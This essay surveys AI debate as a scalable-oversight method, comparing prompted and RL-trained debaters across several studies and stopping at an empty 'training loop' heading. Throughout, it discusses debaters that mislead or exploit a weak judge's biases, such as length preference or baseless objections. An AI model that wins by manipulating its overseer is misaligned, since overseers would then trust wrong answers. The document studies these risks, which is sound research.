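# Do debate results from prompted models hold when the debaters are trained with reinforcement learning?

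## How debate works, and what training the debaters changes

Debate is a method from scalable oversight, a line of research that looks for ways to give capable AI systems accurate feedback on tasks their overseers could not do or check alone. Two language models argue against each other about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who won. For example, if two expert systems narrow their disagreement about a proof thousands of pages long to one step in one lemma, a person who could never check the whole proof may still be able to settle the dispute.

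Researchers have run debates in two ways. Most gave a finished model written instructions (a prompt) to argue a side, then measured how often the judge reached the right verdict. A few also used the verdicts to train the model, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to win. Prompted debates take much less computing power and supply most of the evidence, but the inventors of debate meant it as a training method. The usefulness of that evidence therefore depends largely on whether findings from prompted debaters also hold for trained ones.

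### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer, and the answers may be the same. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

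In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends at a statement that the judge can assess and the other side cannot overturn, much as an amateur who cannot evaluate a single move in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end. The debaters follow a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. If both sides play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

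A comparison with complexity theory makes the idea more exact. Let H be a judge that can check a statement about a question q in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can settle only questions it can check directly, written H(q). If one model supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "∃x H(q, x)", which ask whether any argument passes the check. If an opponent can then give a reply y, the form becomes "∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)", so Alice wins only if some argument of hers survives every possible reply. With polynomially many turns, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and it assumes that both sides play optimally.

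Language models do not debate optimally when first prompted to. The 2018 paper proposed training them through self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results, as AlphaZero did in Go and chess. Because dishonest answers lose debates, this training is meant to make the model's opening answers honest, so the finished system can state its answer without debating.

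The paper's one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and involved no language. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When those pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debates, two players saw the full image and took turns revealing pixels, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and on 74.4% when the liar could change its claim. The players were neither prompted nor trained. To approximate perfect play against a fixed judge, a search program chose each pixel by playing out 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge. The search also exposed weaknesses in the judge, which was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. This was probably because players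 could reveal only the digit's bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to the empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

### One question, two uses

A debate about a science-fiction story, printed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), illustrates the difference. The question is why a family is travelling together. Debater A must argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and Debater B must argue that they hope to make money. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. A quotes a family member, Reba, on the community the family will build and the babies they will have. B quotes Grampa, who talks of a hundred million dollars. Each debater then attacks the other's reading.

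Suppose the judge ends up 70% confident in the missionary answer. In a prompted experiment, the researcher checks the judge's verdict against the correct answer. The result is the share of correct verdicts over a few hundred questions, and the debating model doesn't change during the experiment.

In a training run, the same 70% becomes a reward. A's speech gets 0.7 and B's gets 0.3, regardless of the answer key. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Typically the algorithm draws several speeches for the same side and compares them. Say three speeches defending the money answer score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the last scores highest because of a quotation taken out of context. The update makes such quotations more likely, on this story and on others. If A had pointed out the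 missing context and the judge had accepted the objection, that speech would have scored badly and such quotations would have become less likely. Since A and B are copies of one model, the update also changes the model's next opponent.

The reward varies between studies. In a 2023 research update, Anthropic rewarded each debater with the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the raw score for the opposing answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked the judge for eight votes per debate and rewarded each side with its share, so a side with six votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Training on a model's verdicts like this is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If the reward comes from a checked answer instead, the method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which researchers use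 as a rough upper bound on what a judge's feedback could achieve. Arnesen and colleagues used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs where one is preferred to the other, without an online reinforcement learning loop.

### Why the outcomes can differ

A prompted debate tests the judge against arguments that a model already tends to give, which may be a poor guide to what a practised debater would say. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that their debaters had all been trained for honesty, among other qualities, which may make them worse at defending falsehoods. A judge's success against them may therefore not carry over to debaters who lie well. Training can also reach arguments that the original model would almost never produce, because each small update makes further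 unusual arguments slightly more likely. Training might improve debates too, by teaching debaters to use later rounds to rebut what the opponent said earlier. The same paper calls its prompted results a proxy, since the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters that have converged in training.

Researchers disagree about what debaters will learn from training. The optimistic view relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to stay consistent with everything an opponent might point to, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. In their example, Alice and Bob debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, defending the dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would show green above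 or below the spot too, so Bob now needs another lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a model trained to win should learn not to make claims that an opponent can refute in the eyes of the judge. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a critic can also make the judge's job smaller by focusing the disagreement on one part of a large task, which the judge can then check.

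*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes debate as a game in which a verifier V reads the arguments a and b about an input x. The first player's payoff is the probability that V(x, a, b) = 1, and the second player's is one minus that probability. For problems that such a protocol can decide, the player arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time, so self-play in this game would reward the truth.

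Reinforcement learning could make debate less reliable because it rewards debaters for convincing the judge, and rewards true arguments only as far as they convince. Irving and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and listed ways debate could fail. The judge may hold a false belief that no argument will change, in which case the honest debater loses. Or both debaters may become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that whichever starts lying again first wins. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a 2026 post by the research group Arcadia Alignment, raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. An opponent helps only if the judge can recognise a good rebuttal. Because the opponent is rewarded by the same fallible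 judge, it may also learn to win with baseless objections to true answers. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters themselves, wrote in 2026 that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

For debate to work, the game needs the right incentives, and training has to find the strategies those incentives favor at equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that gradient-based training did not reliably find these strategies in one variant of debate.

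Julian Michael, who co-authored both the 2023 and the 2024 papers from New York University, was asked about manipulation after his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said the method has to rely on the other debater to point manipulation out, backed by rules of good faith that the judge enforces. He seems right that the method depends mainly on the other debater. Both camps accept that training maximises the judge's approval. They disagree about how often a given judge will favour a sound rebuttal over a persuasive falsehood, and how often the judge will favour a persuasive but unsound rebuttal over a sound answer. Experiments with prompted models measure both rates before training, which can change either one.

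### Set-ups and measures

In the debate about the travelling family story, the experimenter assigned the sides and told B to defend the money answer, whether or not the story supported it. One debater in every such match must argue for something wrong. The 2018 proposal let agents choose their answers and presented it as an advantage that nobody has to lie. Its own experiment still assigned sides, with a justification that later work can also use. If an honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to optimal play would adopt it. Other experiments use a proposer, which gives its own answer, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, and a critic, which argues against that answer.

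An experiment also needs a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters. With an information gap, the debaters can read something that the judge cannot, as when only A and B have the story. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, such as a maths problem, but the judge is a weaker model. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues object that using an information gap limits how well an experiment can test debate's promised advantages, since future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning as well as in access to facts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection.

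The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. If only B appeared, the judge would hear about Grampa's money but not about Reba's plans. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, with the consultant defending the wrong answer half of the time. They point out that such training teaches a model to sound truthful when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones.

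Best-of-N sampling imitates some of the pressure of training without changing any weights. The experimenter might sample sixteen opening speeches for the money answer and keep the one the judge scores highest. Anthropic used it to approximate the self-play objective before running reinforcement learning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a version of it to produce debaters of different persuasive strength.

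Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's own answers that are correct, so a proposer that solves 75 problems out of 100 scores 75%, even if the judge rejected them all. Judge hacking means winning through the judge's errors rather than through better answers or arguments, as when a critic wins by writing at length because the judge mistakes length for substance. Some researchers detect it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how well yes/no verdicts track the truth. If 75% of proposals are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information and its MCC is 0 by convention.

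### Two meanings of "hold"

The results could hold under training in two senses. The judge could stay accurate while the debaters learn to win, or the trained model could give better answers. In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael distinguished the two, saying that experiments so far had shown more accurate supervisors, while the aim was more accurate models. Arcadia Alignment likewise treats proposer accuracy after training as the measure that ultimately matters.

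Judge accuracy can fall while the proposer's answers improve. Suppose a proposer is initially right on 60% of problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. Judge accuracy is then 86%. After training, the proposer is right on 75% of problems, but the critic has become so good at arguing against solutions that the judge accepts only 50% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Judge accuracy is now 60%. The proposer can still learn because a correct solution receives more reward on average than a wrong one.

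When the sides are assigned, the debaters never choose an answer, so the experiment can't measure proposer accuracy and provides evidence only about the judge. That evidence is still useful because the tasks for which people want debate have no answer key. On such tasks, as Kenton and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper, nobody can measure accuracy during training and keep the most accurate checkpoint. The developer has to use whatever model the judge's rewards eventually produce.

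## What debates between prompted models showed

Much of the evidence for debate comes from QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers mostly use its hardest questions about science-fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Most readers got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but every reader with unlimited time got them right. A judge who has not read the story can do little better than guess, because general knowledge doesn't help with the facts of an invented world.

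In the first attempts to use debate on the test, people wrote one or two turns of argument for each answer. Kenton and colleagues, who reviewed this work in 2024, reported that the arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate.

### Human debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with practised debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators considered most tempting. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

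After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stopped at 90% on the correct answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.25, and one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when another round would teach them little.

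Over 413 sessions, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued without an opponent. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference.

This is partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, because its arguments didn't fully remove their doubts. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also repeated itself more than people did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% in debates between people.

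Judges were more accurate with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% against 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%). Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate will get better as debaters do. The evidence is weak, since neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but their analysis of the judges' mistakes gives their conclusion some support. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide that evidence better.

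The most important limitation for training, which the same paper acknowledges, is that the dishonest debaters may have overlooked strategies that would have fooled the judge. Nobody can find those strategies by reading debates in which they don't appear. Michael and colleagues thought that finding them would take more optimisation pressure on the debaters, probably with AI systems that can debate well.

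### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden stories, replaced the human debaters with language models, and varied how persuasive the models were. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the quotations that passed. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

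With GPT-4-Turbo arguing, the best model judge reached 76% accuracy in debate, against 54% in consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions. A model judge that read the story got 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one with full access. Human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident, and were right 94% of the time on the roughly two thirds of questions where they were at least 75% confident.

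The debaters in these comparisons used best-of-16 sampling: they generated 16 versions of each speech, and a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive. This second copy had not read the story and was told to choose as the judge would. Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement, in which another model writes several criticisms of a draft, the selecting model picks the most useful one, and the debater revises the speech to address it. Both methods favor speeches likely to persuade the judge, and neither uses the answer key. Best-of-N worked better than critique-and-refinement, but generating more than 16 versions brought no further gain.

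To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of sampling and refinement. They gave each debater an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 200-point lead in rating therefore means winning about 76% of debates. Each debater also got one rating for defending correct answers and another for wrong ones. Models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate for debaters with higher ratings.

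In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because extra sampling helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for the truth, so selecting among samples improves their arguments more when they lie.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to train debaters, because as debaters got better at winning, the judge got better at finding the truth. But it might not hold under training. The underlying language model predicted a debater's rating better than anything else did, so the trend partly reflects general ability and not only the effort to persuade. The trend does also appear among only GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters with different amounts of best-of-N sampling.

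Judge accuracy also depended heavily on the checked quotations. It fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and it was highest when they could only quote. The stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, so in this experiment the debaters who were better at persuading the judge also informed the judge better. That might not hold for a subject with nothing comparable to quote.

The last feature is the judge's bias. GPT-4-Turbo tended to rate longer arguments above shorter ones even when the longer ones were worse, so the researchers set strict word limits. Best-of-16 sampling can exploit such a bias only if at least one of the 16 attempts already appeals to it, while training can keep shifting the debater toward arguments that do over thousands of updates.

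Longer debates didn't help model judges, which did best after one or two rounds. A GPT-3.5 judge got markedly worse after that, while GPT-4-Turbo held steady up to six rounds. Letting human judges question the debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy.

### Judges who see the same material

Kenton and colleagues ran their 2024 debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, to test capability gaps as well as information gaps. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in QuALITY. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered mathematics, formal logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth task combined pictures with text. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

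With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Beating a judge who simply answers the question alone proved harder. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though no judge did as well with a debate as with the article in hand. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B was less accurate with a debate than without one.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate (p = 0.037).
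- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, was less accurate with a debate.

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage for debate to make up for. On that reading, debate gives a small benefit or none when the judge can see everything. They also suspect the comparison is slightly unfair to debate, because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge arguments.

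The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges was also weaker. The team rated five debaters on their opening arguments only. On tasks with a hidden article, the higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On the other tasks, the ratings and verdicts varied little. Choosing the best of four speeches raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for training, since choosing the best of several speeches is meant to approximate training. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

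They suggest a plausible reason for the difference between tasks. A judge who can't see the article depends on the debaters for facts, so a debater who picks better passages changes what the judge knows, whereas a judge who can see the whole maths problem gains less from a better speech. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found something similar on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The debaters' performance stayed flat as their general capability rose, so more capable debaters neither helped nor harmed the judge, whose performance improved with its own general capability.

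All of these results come from debates in which the experimenter picked the sides. Kenton and colleagues also calculated results for open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it believes. They reused the existing debates, asked the model each question directly, and counted the debater who had defended the model's answer as the protagonist. From the consultancies, they kept only those in which the consultant had defended the model's answer. The model's answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden, and 71% of those with pictures.

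In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they followed the protagonist less often, which made them slightly less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Because the protagonist was usually right, the losses in accuracy could outweigh the gains. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, the reverse of the result with assigned sides.

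### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The reversal makes sense if judges tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A judge that agrees with every consultant is right 50% of the time if the experimenter assigns consultants the wrong answer half of the time. If consultants choose their own answers and are right on 84% of questions, the same judge is right 84% of the time, even though it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

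The model judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues scored 54% in consultancy, close to the 50% it would have scored by always agreeing with the consultant. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy is therefore partly due to the rule that half of the consultants must argue for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and say that it would be stronger evidence if judges clearly did better with debate than with no help.

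The objection weakens the comparison of accuracies but does not make consultancy a good training method. A model learns to prefer correct answers only if the judge rewards them more often than wrong ones, and a judge can be 84% accurate without doing so. The difference between how often the judge rewarded correct answers and how often it rewarded wrong ones was larger in open debate than in open consultancy, even where open debate had lower overall accuracy.

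A fairer test would let the consultant try as hard as the debaters do. A reader commenting on the work of Kenton and colleagues proposed sampling eight arguments for each answer and submitting the one that the judge finds most convincing. If that argument usually supported the true answer, a single model trained on approval would tend towards the truth without debate, and debate would have to improve on that. The commenter thought it would be even better to train the consultant to convince the judge. The *NYU debate training update* later gave this concern some support, reporting that in baselines without debate's distinctive features, judges also became more accurate as debaters improved.

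Debate also worked better than consultancy when human judges already had opinions on the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people from two groups with different prior beliefs assessed factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. A consultant that agreed with people tended to entrench their beliefs, true or false, and people often resisted one that disagreed. Experiments on QuALITY can't test the effect of prior beliefs, because judges have no views about a story they haven't read.

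### Critics with something to add

By 2026 the question had shifted from whether debate helps to when it does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic then decided whether to agree with it. The judge saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic, so no model had to defend an answer that it would have marked as wrong.

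The study scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Like the MCC, macro-F1 is low for a judge that approves everything. If 75% of solutions are correct, such a judge scores only 0.43.

Debate helped three pairs considerably and had no effect on the other two. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had independently checked the solution, based on the researchers' review of transcripts.

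| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
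| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure.

They explain the split with two requirements. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims. If the critic says that a program fails on a particular input, for example, a judge that checks will trace the program on that input. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges more often just noted that the critic disagreed. The gpt-oss critic was also slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect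 acquired the critic's ability to spot errors.

A critic that is good at checking solutions doesn't help a judge that checks them equally well, even when checking a solution is easier than finding one. Checking was easier for the debaters in all five pairs. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, yet two of the pairs gained nothing from debate.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both parts of the condition also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The group's post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, instead describes the split as a threshold of judge capability above which debate helps. Raw problem-solving ability is a poor guide to where that threshold lies. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles alone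 and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. However, the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so the two figures aren't really comparable.

Commenters on the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* raised two further objections. One was that a judge's F1 can improve even if the judge is only guessing. On a set where half of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more solutions, so a gain of several points over consultancy might reflect only a lower approval rate.

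The error rates suggest that the gains are mostly real. In the three pairs that benefited, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct solutions stayed roughly the same. If the judge had only become stricter, it would have rejected more correct solutions too. On the programming problems, debate still did better than two independent consultants, so the gain did not come simply from running more models.

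The other objection, that the format is not adversarial, is harder to answer. The critic reasons its way to a stance before the speeches begin, and both debaters can see that reasoning. One commenter said this sounded less like adversarial debate than like a grader with extra scaffolding. The researchers agreed that the format is not adversarial, since their critic reports its own assessment of the solution. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution would have an incentive to object to every solution, and this experiment doesn't show how the judge would respond to such a critic.

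The study also has the most direct evidence on rebuttals. When the researchers removed every speech after the opening ones, the three successful pairs reached the same verdicts as in full debates 94% to 99% of the time, with statistically indistinguishable macro-F1 scores. The critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement over consultancy. Shortening the debates didn't help the pairs that had gained nothing from full ones. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to judging finished models, since speeches that don't change a verdict could still help a model that is learning from them.

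### Debaters who may change their minds

In all these experiments, debaters wrote ordinary prose and the judge had to weigh the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues point out that the 2018 proposal was stricter, because the debate had to narrow to a part that the judge could assess. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the looser format.

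Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, proposed replacing adversarial debate with a collaborative exchange. They gave expert-level questions to two strong models and kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, each model looks for the premise or step on which the two answers diverge, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The exchange ends when the models agree or run out of turns. If one model has converted a unit wrongly, for instance, the hope is that it will notice the mistake once the discussion reaches the conversion.

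The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the models they judged. Across 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models, they were right an average of 49.2% of the time after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading two arguments written independently, and 19.6% when they answered alone.

The figure for debate is striking because tossing a coin between the two models' answers would give 50%. Debate beat the two independent arguments in only four of the 12 combinations, and never by more than three points. Unlike ordinary consultancy, the independent-arguments baseline shows the judge both answers, so a judge can't do well or badly just by agreeing with whoever speaks. On these questions, letting the models attack each other seems to have made a weak judge's task harder. With stronger judges, debate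 had a small advantage over disagreement resolution.

The result for disagreement resolution is weak evidence about judging, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini accepted what they agreed on 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the correct answer. Always believing the more accurate model of each pair would have given 64.6%. The method also assumes that the models are trying to be right, as Jiang and colleagues state. They did not train any models with it, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the same wrong answer. A judge that accepts almost any consensus would rarely catch such an error.

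### Four claims to test

The prompted experiments leave four claims that training could confirm or overturn.

1. Stronger debaters make judges more accurate. If this holds under training, a fixed judge should become more accurate as the debaters learn to beat their earlier versions. The prompted evidence is good when the debaters can quote facts that the judge lacks and thin when the judge sees everything.

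2. Debate beats consultancy. A fair test needs a consultant that has had as much training as the debaters. It should also report how often the judge approves wrong answers, because overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right to begin with.

3. Rebuttals add little. A judge who reads only the opening speeches should reach nearly the same verdicts as one who reads the full debate. Prompted models may simply be bad at rebuttal, in which case training could prove this claim wrong and debate would be better for it.

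4. A critic helps only when it has an advantage over the judge. Debate should stop helping once the judge can classify answers as well as the critic can, or once it no longer checks what the critic tells it. Training changes the critic, so a pair of models that meets this condition at the start of a run may not meet it at the end.

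## Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, before Khan and colleagues published their evidence that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic posted an update on experiments that used reinforcement learning to make Claude 2 better at winning debates. The work was unfinished, and Radhakrishnan asked whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research at all. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues described it as the only earlier work to train debaters for scalable oversight.

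The experiments followed a plan that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham had written for Anthropic and New York University. Its most important departure from the 2018 proposal is that it trains the judge as well as the debaters, using questions whose answers the researchers know. Debate training normally updates only the debaters, as Wells and colleagues (2026) note in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. The plan also has the judge read the whole exchange, doesn't require the debate to narrow to a single point, and lets the judge leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Anthropic left this last option out of its first runs for simplicity.

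### One argument each

The task was again QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge and the four possible answers cut to two. Anthropic used 1,586 questions for training and kept 500 for testing. As in the study by Khan and colleagues, the judge was told to trust only quotations that a program had found in the story. Even a harmless copying mistake caused a quotation to be labelled as unverified.

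Two of the published debates show the limits of this check. In one, the debaters argue over whether Dan takes Blote to a time-machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer is the prison, and the best evidence is Dan's line "This is where they do time", spoken as their machine passes through a barred door. The program labelled that quotation unverified, while every quotation in the argument for the factory passed. A judge that followed its instructions would have discounted the best evidence for the right answer. In the other debate, one side uses the same line, in which a character laughs, as evidence about two different scenes. The line is labelled verified because it appears in the story, but the program doesn't check whether it supports the claim.

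Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, though it could try to answer the objections it expected. Anthropic had previously tried debates with several rounds, but the models failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence. The single-argument format removed much of what is supposed to make lying hard, because neither debater could reply to a misleading quotation in the other's argument. This may not matter much for prompted models, whose rebuttals seem to add little, but it also meant that training couldn't teach the debaters to rebut each other.

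### Checks before training

Reinforcement learning was expensive, so Anthropic first ran debates with prompted models and set three conditions for going further.

1. The debater had to produce reasonable arguments for both correct and incorrect answers. A model that refused to defend a wrong answer, or did it in an obviously confused way, would have been useless as an opponent.

2. Selecting arguments that the judge found convincing had to make the debater win more. Anthropic used best-of-N sampling for this. To save computation, the judge compared each candidate with a dummy opponent that merely asserted the other answer.

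3. The judge had to do better with the debate than without it, including when the judge without the debate could reason step by step before answering. It didn't have to match a judge that had read the story, which Anthropic thought would probably require training the judge.

The second condition requires measuring how good a debater is at winning. Anthropic used Elo ratings, which predict how often one debater will beat another from the gap between their ratings. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates.

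Anthropic treated each combination of a model and a value of N as a separate player. Every player debated every other, and a player won when the judge chose its side. The rating therefore measures success with one particular judge. If a judge always preferred the longer argument, the debater with the longest arguments would have the highest rating.

Anthropic wanted Elo to rise steadily as N increased, and it did. When a reader pointed out that the same judge had both selected the arguments and decided the debates, Radhakrishnan agreed that the result was mostly a sanity check. If using the judge to select arguments had not raised Elo, training debaters to win with that same judge would have been hopeless.

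Kenton and colleagues defended the same order of work in their 2024 study, calling it sensible to check how debate behaves with prompted models before training with it. But Anthropic's conditions tested only whether training could get started. None of them required judge accuracy to rise with the debaters' Elo, so they did not test whether training would make verdicts more accurate. Even a stricter test of prompted models would have had limits because, as Wells and colleagues point out, statistics from ordinary prompted debates describe only the point where training begins.

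### The training loop

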